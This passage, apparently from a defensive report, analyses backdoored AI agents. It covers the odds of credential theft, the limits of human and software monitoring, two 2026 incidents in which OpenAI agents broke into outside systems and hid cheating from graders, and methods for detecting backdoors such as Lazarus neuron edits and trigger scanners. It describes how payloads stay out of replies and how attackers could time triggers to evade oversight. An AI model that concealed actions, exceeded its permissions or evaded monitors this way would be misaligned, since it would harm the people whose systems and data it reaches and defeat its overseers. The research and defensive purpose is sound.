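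The researchers in all these studies also knew the trigger, which a real defender would not, so they could measure whether a remedy had brought the attack success rate to 0%, 8% or 76%. If the company in the example had trained its downloaded model on a month of clean work, the model would have kept fixing bugs and tidying files at any of those rates, and the company would have had no way to tell which rate applied.

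## What changes when nobody checks the actions

A company that can't tell how often its model will produce a payload has to plan for it to do so. A person who checks the agent's work could stop the upload before it runs. If they missed it, they might still find it in a log soon enough to change the passwords before the attacker used them. They could also report the upload to the website that hosts the checkpoint and to everyone else who runs the model, so that others stop using it. Premise 4 is that without such a person, a triggered action takes effect, recurs and goes unnoticed for longer.

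### How many harmful actions to expect

Suppose an agent makes $N$ runs, a share $q$ of them contain the trigger, the payload appears in a share $p$ of the triggered runs, and a check stops a share $c$ of the harmful actions before they take effect. The expected number of harmful actions that take effect is

$$N \times q \times p \times (1-c)$$

If twenty companies run the same downloaded checkpoint and each gives it fifty tasks a day, they will make 100,000 runs in 100 days. If the trigger occurs in one run in a thousand and the payload appears in 8% of triggered runs, there will be about 100 triggered runs and 8 attempted uploads. All 8 take effect if nobody checks the actions, while a check that catches 90% of them reduces the expected number to 0.8.

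Even if an average of only 0.8 uploads get through, the chance that at least one does is about 55%. For this kind of payload, that chance matters more than the average, because a single stolen password file may be all the attacker wants. The check would need to catch about 99.4% of attempts to reduce the chance to 5%.

A date trigger changes the numbers completely. Before the chosen date $q$ is 0, and afterwards it is 1:

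| Trigger | Triggered runs out of 100,000 | Uploads with no check | Uploads with a 90% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs in one run in 1,000 | 100 | 8 | 0.8 |
| A date that has passed | 100,000 | 8,000 | 800 |

The uploads would start at all twenty companies on the same day and continue at about 80 a day. A check that stops 90% of them, which was nearly good enough for the rare trigger, would let about 8 through every day.

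These figures assume that everyone keeps using the model whatever happens. But somebody might discover an upload and stop it, so other things matter besides the catch rate.

### Noticing an upload and telling other people

Someone who reads the logs the next morning can't stop anything, so for them $c$ is 0. They can still expose the backdoor. If each of the 8 uploads has an independent 30% chance of being noticed, the chance that somebody notices at least one is

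$$1-0.7^8 \approx 94\%$$

Checks that miss most harmful actions could still reveal a backdoor. This is a good reason to keep logs and read some of them, even where nobody has time to approve each action.

How much the discovery helps depends on whom the discoverer tells. Suppose the 8 uploads would fall at random among the twenty companies. If the first discovery made all the companies stop immediately, each upload would happen only if nobody had noticed an earlier one, and the expected number would be

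$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} 0.7^k \approx 3.1$$

If the company that noticed simply switched to another model and told nobody, an earlier discovery would prevent a later upload only when both fell at the same company, which has a chance of one in twenty:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \left(1-\frac{0.3}{20}\right)^k \approx 7.6$$

A company that discovers an upload and tells no one prevents less than half an upload, on average, while one that reports it promptly prevents about five. Cleaning up quietly would mainly protect that company, and most of the companies would never see a second upload. If the trigger is one company's folder name, however, all the uploads would happen at that company, and it could protect itself without telling anyone.

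Reports help less when the payloads come quickly. With the date trigger, somebody would almost certainly notice on the first day, but if the companies took three days to hear about it and shut the model down, there would be about 240 uploads in the meantime.

Some users may never hear that their model has a backdoor. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) point out in *Model-as-a-Trojan* that no single vendor can patch malicious behaviour in published weights. The hosting site can delete its copy of a checkpoint, but not the copies on other people's computers.

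### When the chances are not independent

The 94% figure assumes that each upload has an independent chance of being discovered, which might not be true at a real company. The uploads would probably use the same command in similar tasks, and the same person might review all of them. Suppose the 30% arises because three in ten reviewers would always recognise the command and the other seven never would. If one reviewer checks all 8 uploads, the chance of discovery is still 30%, and more uploads would not raise it.

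Software checks have the same weakness. In *SilentCall*, the study of agents that upload the user's credentials after a certain date, Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. On 10,007 calls, it caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. But all the malicious calls had the same payload, placed in different conversations. The researchers say the perfect score shows how consistently the monitor catches that payload, not how well it would catch others. If a monitor misses an attacker's payload once, it may well miss it every time, at every company that uses the monitor.

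Twenty people at twenty companies would probably be more independent than twenty copies of one monitor, because they have different habits and levels of knowledge. One engineer who wonders about a strange line in a log may be enough to expose a backdoor. A comparison of average catch rates leaves out this advantage of human checking.

### What the user reads in *SilentCall*

Whether a reviewer notices a harmful action also depends on what they read. Once people stop reviewing an agent's individual actions, they may still read its closing message, which is much shorter and written for them. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how often that message mentioned the upload.

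None of the replies to triggered requests mentioned the upload when the models always chose the most probable next token. With more random sampling, fewer than 0.4% of replies mentioned it at every setting. The researchers searched the replies for text that identified the payload and checked the matches by hand, so they might have missed a vague allusion.

When the researchers gave the original model the same upload and its result as part of the conversation, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The backdoored models had therefore learned to leave it out, although the researchers never rewarded them for silence. The researchers had made each poisoned example by adding one tool call to an ordinary conversation and leaving the reply that followed unchanged. The models learned to make the extra call and then write the reply they would have written anyway.

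When the upload appeared, it came with the correct tool call for the request 95% to 97% of the time, so the user would usually also receive the work they had asked for. A user who read only the replies would have almost no chance of noticing any single upload, and reading more replies wouldn't help. The record of tool calls would still show the upload, unless the attacker had also found a way to change the record.

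Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that users will review each call at first and switch to automatic approval as the model keeps giving correct results. Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced Claude Code users makes this plausible. But *SilentCall* had no human participants, so its claim that a person would be unlikely to notice the upload among legitimate calls is a reasonable but untested guess.

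### How long discovery took in two incidents

No attacks with backdoored agents are known, so there are no records of how long victims take to discover them. The closest evidence comes from two incidents in 2026 that did not involve backdoors. In both, OpenAI's models entered other organisations' systems during internal training and testing, which nobody had intended. One system was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The other belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

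| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 19 June (18 June in the United States) | 11–13 July |
| The victim learns of it | 11 September, from an email | By 16 July, from its own investigation |
| OpenAI identifies the incident | By 12 August | 20 July |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 10 September | 20 July |
| The public learns that OpenAI's models did it | 24 September | 21 July |

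The Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. It then emailed a public address for reporting security problems, and staff at the responsible agency, Services Australia, first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, so it had apparently been open for nearly three months to anyone who could find it. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

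The harm seems to have been limited. The portal held combined statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that its model had accessed patient records. But the model had retrieved internal files and credentials, according to the OpenAI statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). In its first email, OpenAI had told the agency that there was no evidence of access to credentials. A victim who relied on that email might not have changed them, so even a prompt report could have failed to help undo the damage.

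Nobody at Services Australia had noticed the breach either. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the government's investigation will examine why its systems failed to detect it. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions all along, but it found the breach only while reviewing billions of earlier runs, a review prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the records might have gone unread for much longer.

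In the Hugging Face case, people at OpenAI saw warning signs well before the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity by agents in a security test. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Staff shut down an internal service on 5 July after finding that agents had taken control of it. The tests resumed on 7 July. Four days later, agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

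Hugging Face ended the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection four days later and contacted Hugging Face, after staff investigating a new alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Most of what is known about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. The company had asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

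Withdrawing the model also took time, even though OpenAI controlled every copy. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work using that model family and locked the weights. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint. Nobody has a list of all the copies of a downloaded model or the authority to shut them down.

The figure of 54 days is a poor forecast for a company with a backdoored agent, because OpenAI had far more runs to search than a small company would, and far more security staff. If anything, known incidents make discovery look faster than it is, because they exclude the ones nobody discovered. If a date-triggered backdoor went unnoticed for 54 days at the twenty companies, it would make about 4,300 uploads.

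Developers still largely decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24. The Australian government has since announced a reporting duty and a new regulator as part of a law it plans to put to parliament in 2027. Such a duty could shorten the 29 days between discovery and report, but not the 54 days before discovery.

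### Would a person have approved it anyway?

The strongest objection to premise 4 is that people are poor checkers, so removing them changes little. Users accept nearly all permission prompts, which plausibly leads to approval fatigue. In *SilentCall*, the upload usually came alongside a call the user wanted. At OpenAI, trained staff investigated an alert about real misbehaviour and let the test continue.

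Monitoring software makes the problem worse if it sends uncertain cases to people for review. Suppose one of the twenty companies used the monitor from *SilentCall*, and the company's agent made ten tool calls per task. At the measured error rate, the monitor would flag eight or nine harmless calls a day. A real upload would occur about once every 250 days, after more than 2,000 false alarms. By then, the person handling the alarms would probably no longer be reading them carefully.

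Even so, a bad checker is better than none:

| Chance that the person stops an upload | Uploads that take effect, out of 8 | Chance of stopping at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0% |
| 5% | 7.6 | 34% |
| 30% | 5.6 | 94% |

A person who stops only one upload in twenty prevents very little directly, but has about a one-in-three chance of finding the backdoor if the chances are independent and the person realises what they have stopped. The second condition is hard to meet, because someone can reject an odd command and let the agent carry on without discovering the backdoor. Staff at OpenAI similarly found real misbehaviour without seeing how serious it was.

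The objection is correct about a person who approves everything without looking. But that person's agent was already working under limited oversight, and the approval prompt only hid this. The objection therefore shows that more agents are unwatched than their harness settings suggest, and that a company can't solve the problem by switching the prompts back on. It doesn't show that backdoors are harmless in unwatched agents.

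A stronger version of the objection is that software could do the checking instead of a person. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face attack. The agents in the attack had run without this reviewer. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI sells the reviewer and tested it after the attack. Breaking into another company's systems also takes many tool calls, which gives the reviewer many chances to raise the alarm, while a backdoor's upload may take only one. Premise 4 is true of agents that neither people nor software check. How far it applies to agents under software review depends on how well the review catches a payload chosen to evade it.

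### Backdoors and ordinary faults

The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents needed no attacker, and much of the concern about unwatched agents isn't specific to backdoors. An agent that sends out a password file by mistake does the same damage as one that somebody altered to send it, and the formula for expected harm works for either if $q$ is the share of runs in which the fault appears. If unwatched agents turn out to cause serious accidents often, that will be reason enough to watch them more closely, even if nobody ever plants a backdoor.

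An attacker can choose the payload, though, while an accident is usually less targeted. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was trying to answer a question about public spending on medicines, and presumably had no further use for the credentials it retrieved. Someone who had planned the breach would have intended to use the credentials, and would probably have picked a portal with patient records.

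An altered model may also be less open about what it did. The original model in *SilentCall* mentioned the upload in most of its replies, so a user who read them would have a good chance of learning about an accidental upload. The backdoored versions' replies gave no sign of it. But models can also learn to conceal things without an attacker. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face attack sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, although they wrote openly about it in their reasoning.

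The largest difference is in whether a good record justifies checking an agent less. Suppose an agent has done 7,000 tasks (140 days of work at fifty tasks a day) without causing any harm that a person would have noticed. If its faults are accidental and its work stays the same, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it causes such harm in fewer than about 3 tasks in 7,000. It is then reasonable to check the agent less. But the same record is no evidence against a backdoor that waits for a later date.

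An attacker can exploit this by choosing a trigger date a year after publication, so that users see a year of good results and may stop checking. The attacker could also pick a public holiday, when even the companies that still read their logs would have fewer staff reading them.

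## Checking a model before it is deployed

The company can prevent all of this harm by rejecting the backdoored model before giving it any work. Tests on ordinary prompts seldom include the trigger, so most other checks examine where the model came from, how its weights differ from an earlier version, or its internal activity as it processes text.

### Where the weights and the data came from

A digital signature shows who published a checkpoint. A program computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone changes even one weight in the file. The publisher uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the matching public key can then confirm that the publisher signed exactly this file.

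Checking the publisher's signature would reveal whether an intruder had swapped the checkpoint on the hosting site or in the company's own storage, but it would not detect a backdoor that was already there when the publisher signed the model. In the example, the stranger could have signed the altered model, and the signature would have been valid.

In a conference talk abstract from the software security organisation OWASP (2026), the speakers describe a backdoor they built by inserting 136 kilobytes of extra weights between two layers of a security model from Cisco. The model has 8 billion weights, which usually take up about 16 gigabytes. According to the abstract, the addition passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison, presumably because the original weights are unchanged and the new ones are stored separately. A company therefore has to verify everything it loads, including any add-ons and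 the code that runs the model. A model file can also contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads it, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Malware scanners look for such code, but they can't recognise a backdoor made of weights.

A company can also refuse models from publishers it has no reason to trust. The Russian news report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) says Microsoft is adding such a restriction to Foundry, its platform for AI models, along with checks on where models come from. Microsoft is still working on signatures and automatic analysis of weights. Choosing a reputable publisher makes a deliberate backdoor much less likely, but it protects less against poisoned data the publisher collected unknowingly.

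A developer that records the source of every training document and trace can leave out contributors it can't identify. If a source later turns out to be hostile, the developer can also work out which of its models learned from that source. But it can't identify poisoned data from these records alone, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and third-party models it relies on.

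### How good a data filter has to be

A developer can filter training data for poison before using it. Suppose $M$ poisoned documents reach the filter, the filter removes a share $f$ of them, and the backdoor needs $k$ documents to take hold. The attack fails only if fewer than $k$ get through:

$$M(1-f) < k \qquad\text{or}\qquad f > 1-\frac{k}{M}$$

If a backdoor needed 0.1% of a training set of a billion documents, $k$ would be a million, and an attacker with 10,000 documents would fail without any filter at all. If 250 documents are enough at any size, as they were for the backdoor that produced gibberish, the filter has much more to do:

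| Poisoned documents that reach the filter | Share the filter must remove |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 75% |
| 10,000 | More than 97.5% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.75% |

An attacker can respond to a better filter by publishing more poisoned documents. These documents will resemble each other, so a filter that misses one will probably miss many. A stricter filter also removes clean text, and an error rate of even 1% would remove ten million clean documents out of a billion.

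A mediocre filter might be enough to stop backdoors that trigger actions. In the pretraining tests by Hu and colleagues, the rare string almost never set off the malicious command at a tenth of the full dose of poison. A filter that removed 90% of the poison might therefore have stopped that attack, but this is an optimistic guess because the tests used only one model per dose. In the online shop, the attack needed between 80 and 100 poisoned traces. If the attacker supplied 100, a filter that caught a quarter of them would probably have been enough, but if the attacker supplied 1,000, it would have to catch more than 90%.

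### Lazarus, a backdoor made by editing a few neurons

Data filters don't stop an attacker who edits a finished checkpoint. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated such an attack, called Lazarus. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes an attacker who can change a model's stored weights, for example through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Models that a company built for itself are therefore also exposed. The attacker doesn't have to train anything and needs only enough computing power to run the model.

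A neuron in a language model is a small unit that responds to a certain pattern in the model's internal activity and adds something to that activity. Some neurons almost never respond to ordinary inputs, so changing them hardly affects how the model handles those inputs. Lazarus repurposes about ten of these neurons to detect the trigger and force particular tokens into the output. One neuron forces one token, and several in a row can produce a whole command. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах*, a simple classifier trained on only about 50 examples could detect the trigger in an input from the model's internal activity.

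TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes one of the tests. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, changed 10 neurons in an 8-billion-weight model designed for command-line work and gave the agent a web server to repair. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a common connection error, which was the trigger, the agent downloaded and ran an outside script. In another demonstration, the trigger was the arrival of 2027. The altered agent passed the standard safety evaluations, and Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Neither TechRadar nor Help Net Security reports an attack success rate or a false-trigger rate.

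### Comparing a checkpoint with its original

A Lazarus edit is easy to find for anyone who has the original weights. Let $w_j$ be the weights of neuron $j$ in the original and $w'_j$ its weights in the checkpoint under test. One way to measure how much the neuron has changed is

$$r_j = \frac{\lVert w'_j - w_j \rVert}{\lVert w_j \rVert}$$

Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many neurons slightly, whereas a Lazarus edit changes a few neurons a lot and leaves the rest unchanged. The edit therefore makes a few values of $r_j$ stand out, and the tester has to look at the largest values rather than the average. In a typical model with 8 billion weights, ten neurons account for roughly 120,000 weights, or 0.0015% of the total, so changing them would barely move an average over the whole model. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and again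 after each update.

The comparison is much less useful for detecting a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, because the company in the example knew that it was downloading a fine-tuned model and would have expected small changes throughout the weights. Some fine-tuned backdoors do leave statistical traces. Haryati and Zychlinski report that Pallakonda and colleagues could detect their date-triggered backdoor by auditing the distribution of the weights, or by sampling the model's output with much more randomness than usual. But Pallakonda and colleagues had made the backdoor themselves, and a company with a stranger's checkpoint doesn't know what traces to expect.

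A tester can compare two models' outputs as well as their weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (zxsimon) describes a group that first searched for triggers with large numbers of synthetic prompts and found nothing of interest. They then compared a model with 7 billion weights to its public original, looking for the input tokens after which the two models' predictions differed most, and these tokens gave them starting points for a search. Fine-tuning also changes many predictions for reasons unrelated to backdoors, so a large difference is worth investigating but doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

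Ordinary test scores are a poor way to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* compared poisoned models with a control fine-tuned on clean data. Their accuracy was mostly similar on three general tests. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. A buyer would have no matching control and could easily attribute such a change to fine-tuning.

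None of these comparisons can detect a backdoor that was already in the original model. A backdoor from pretraining data would be in both versions, so the comparison would show no difference. A perfect match shows only that nobody has changed the weights since that original, which helps rule out tampering by a stranger on a public website but not poisoning in the original developer's training data.

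### AI agents as auditors

Microsoft also suggests having AI agents inspect the weights. Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that the most capable agents can spot abnormal edits if asked to look, but that reliable detection requires the original weights. He added that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Attackers can use the same agents. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, discovered most of the Lazarus technique on its own, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

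Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for these AI auditors. He also objected that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an auditor would catch an edit an attacker had designed to evade it. Both criticisms seem fair. The reports by Help Net Security and TechRadar contain no such figures either, so a company has little basis for deciding how far to rely on an AI auditor.

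The false-positive rate, the share of clean models that an auditor wrongly flags, matters a great deal because backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose a website receives 10,000 new models and one of them has a backdoor. An auditor with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 100 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate them to find the one real case. At a rate of 0.01%, there would be about one false alarm. Microsoft hasn't supplied the false-positive rate, and an auditor might be excellent or nearly useless depending on it.

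### Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

A tester without a clean original can search for the trigger instead. Trying every possibility is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ strings of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by using text that the model had memorised from its training data. The backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

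The scanner requires the model's files, but no further training and no knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, which produces 510 pieces of text, some of them close copies of training examples.
2. It groups similar pieces of text and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group. Biologists use a similar method to find repeated patterns in DNA.
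3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

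Here $x$ is a candidate, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the measurements. A low total indicates a likely trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ depends on attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token affects the processing of the others. In the backdoored models, attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger was unusually low. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable, as happens when the model always answers a trigger with the same sentence. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer very unlikely.

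The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because incomplete versions often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of these themselves, using the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents* with small changes, and they also scanned 13 clean models:

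| Models | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|
| Backdoor that repeats a hostile sentence | 36 of 41 |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | 5 of 6 |
| No backdoor | 0 of 13 |

When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger had usually dropped out in step 2 or failed to reach the top ten in step 3. In one successful case, the scanner found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner also outperformed two earlier methods on the hostile-sentence backdoor in all four model families compared. One of those methods was BAIT, which had also missed the length triggers.

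The scanner raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. False alarms would be less of a problem than with an AI auditor, because the scanner also supplies a candidate trigger, which a tester can put into a few new prompts to see whether the model misbehaves.

### What the scanner would miss

A tester can run the scanner without knowing the payload, but still has to decide which changes in behaviour count in step 4. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. The second was based on a program that searches for known security weaknesses. Neither test involved an agent's actions. To find the upload at the invented company, a tester would probably need a score for unexpected tool calls and a harness in which the model could make them. The folder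 name also appeared in the middle of a file listing, whereas the scanner puts candidate triggers in front of the prompt.

The scanner cannot recover anything from some other backdoors. A Lazarus edit involves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise, and a length trigger isn't a string. Even ordinary fine-tuning may leave little to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

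Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can use triggers that vary with the context, or train a model to ignore everything except the exact trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the payload is always the same and may miss triggers that owners plant to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

### What the TrojAI programme achieved

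The scanner uses trigger inversion, a family of methods that work backwards from a finished model to an input that makes it misbehave. TrojAI, an American research programme that began in 2020 and whose final report appeared in January 2026, compared this approach with weight analysis. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models they had no part in training. Research teams submitted detectors, and government and university laboratories tested them on data the teams couldn't see.

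Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues report that it was fast and worked best on small models, when the tester had reference models for comparison. It was much less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion needed far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

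Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting a detector from one to the other took the teams a lot of work. The programme also encountered what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. For instance, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. Natural trojans make trigger searches harder to interpret, because a detector that finds an input with a strange effect may have found a weakness that nobody planted. The difference may not matter to a company deciding whether to use the model, but it does matter to one deciding whether to accuse the publisher.

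Reese and colleagues consider traditional backdoor detection obsolete for large language models because the number of possible inputs is huge and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner, published about two weeks after the date on their report, shows that searching for fixed phrases is feasible when the model has memorised them. The scanner does little to detect abstract triggers, so the report's broader judgement still holds.

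### Probes of a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads them. In its most common form, it scores an input $x$ by

$$s(x) = v \cdot h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer and $v$ is a direction that separates two kinds of example. In 2024, a few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained probes of this kind on its backdoored models. Matsuoka gives the result as an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen input on which the model was about to misbehave scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes achieved this although the examples used to find $v$ were general contrasts that had nothing to do with the trigger.

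This result was impressive, but it doesn't solve the problem of checking a model in advance. A probe can recognise the misbehaviour only when it is about to happen, so a tester who never presents the trigger gets no warning. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this objection, calling it unrealistic to expect a tester to have prompts that activate the backdoor. Matsuoka also doubts that the result would carry over to other families of models or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

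Later work has confirmed that a trigger can be fairly easy to detect once it is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch to another language. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and some of these features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But for many of the best detectors, switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language, and switching them on rarely caused it to. Switching off features in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, could suppress the behaviour. A defender who finds a feature that responds to the trigger therefore can't assume that disabling it will disable the backdoor.

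Finding an unknown trigger from the model's internals is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, made the task easier by assuming the payload was known. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement about the year, rather than random strings. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### A search that starts from activations

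Haselhorst and colleagues reported better results in September 2026. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and adds up the gaps between their activations over all layers $l$:

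$$s_2(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert$$

Prompts with unusually large gaps may be close to the trigger. The tester needs the suspect model's weights and enough computing power for brief fine-tuning, but doesn't need the model's true original.

They tested the method on their own backdoored models and on models made by others, using 518 groups of ten prompts, and ranked the groups by the size of the gap. A second version of the score compares only the direction of the activations and ignores their size. For a replica of the hostile-sentence backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, this version's ten highest-ranked groups scored 0.34, where an ideal ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. Scores for the other seven backdoors ranged from 0.30 to 0.74. The top of the list would therefore have given a tester useful clues in every case, though often mixed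 with irrelevant prompts.

The exact trigger usually produced a much stronger signal than similar prompts did. In one model, the backdoor responded to people who were obsessed with Harry Potter. Triggered prompts were about 204 standard deviations above the normal gap, while similar prompts that did not set off the backdoor were only 3.7 above it. For two other backdoors, the similar prompts were less than one standard deviation above normal. A tester who doesn't know the trigger depends on these weaker signals and on having suitable prompts in the test set. The researchers specified a few groups related to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. That argument is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but much less so for a folder name used at one company.

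Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that this can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. However, their attacker matched the activations only on inputs without the trigger. The adversarial backdoors in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* are trained to match the clean model's activations on inputs with the trigger too. No attacker can match the activations at every layer, because two models with the same activations at the last layer would produce the same output, but matching the layers that a detector relies on might be enough to evade it.

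### Who can use which check

| Check | The model's developer | A company that downloads the weights | A customer with only remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and recording training data | Yes | Only for its own fine-tuning data | No |
| Verifying a signature | Yes | Yes, if the publisher signed the files | No |
| Comparing with the original weights | Yes | Yes, if the original is available | No |
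| Scanning for memorised triggers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examining activations | Yes | Yes, with enough expertise | No |
| Testing with chosen prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer can use every check, and some take little effort. If it records a hash of each checkpoint when training ends and verifies the hash before every deployment, it will detect a Lazarus edit made in between without analysing any neurons. Poison in its own training data is the hardest problem for the developer, because it has no earlier clean version of the model to compare against.

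A customer who uses a model over the internet can't confirm which weights produce the answers. They can vary the date and length of their test prompts and, if the service allows it, sample the answers with more randomness. For everything else they have to rely on the developer, so it makes sense to ask which checks the developer carried out and whether an outsider has confirmed the results.

The company in the example had the weights and could have run most of the checks. It probably had no outside signature it could trust, and comparing the model with the original would have shown the broad changes that any fine-tuned model has. The scanner might have recovered the folder name if the model had memorised it and someone had adapted the scanner's last step to look for uploads. Downloading the original developer's release would have been simpler and would have avoided this backdoor, but the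 company would have lost any improvements from the stranger's fine-tuning.

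## Limiting what a deployed model can do

No check can rule out a backdoor, so a company that deploys a model also has to decide how much the model could do if the check was wrong. Microsoft's post *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which presented the Lazarus attack, covers deployed agents as well as the inspection of weights. According to Help Net Security's summary, it advises companies to give agents only the permissions they need, run agent-written code in isolated environments, restrict outbound network traffic, and require human approval for high-impact tool calls.

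### Why a limit works without the trigger

A backdoor is in the weights, but the harm happens elsewhere. To steal the password file, the model needs an account that can open the file and a network connection to the stranger's server. Let $R$ be the set of permissions that a payload requires and $G$ the set that the company has granted to the agent. The payload can do its damage only if

$$R \subseteq G$$

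Removing one element of $R$ from $G$ is enough to stop it. The trigger doesn't appear in the condition, so the company doesn't need to suspect a backdoor, let alone know whether its trigger is a folder name, a date or the length of the input. The security company LevelBlue compares a backdoored model that has tools to a malicious insider, who can act only within the privileges of their own account. Companies already limit what each employee's account can reach, partly to reduce the harm an insider could do.

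A limit of this kind also has the same effect on every attempt. In the earlier example with a date trigger, a check that caught 90% of uploads still let 800 of 8,000 through, while a firewall rule that blocks the stranger's server stops all 8,000. But if the rule has a gap that fits the payload, all 8,000 uploads succeed.

Something other than the model has to enforce limits on what it can do. Instructions are only more text for the altered weights to process, so a backdoored agent may ignore one that forbids it to open the password file, whereas an operating system can refuse to open the file. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment it runs in, and warns that a poor choice in any of the last three can expose even a well-trained model. This division also helps a company whose model has a backdoor, because restrictions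 on the tools and the environment stay in place whatever the weights contain.

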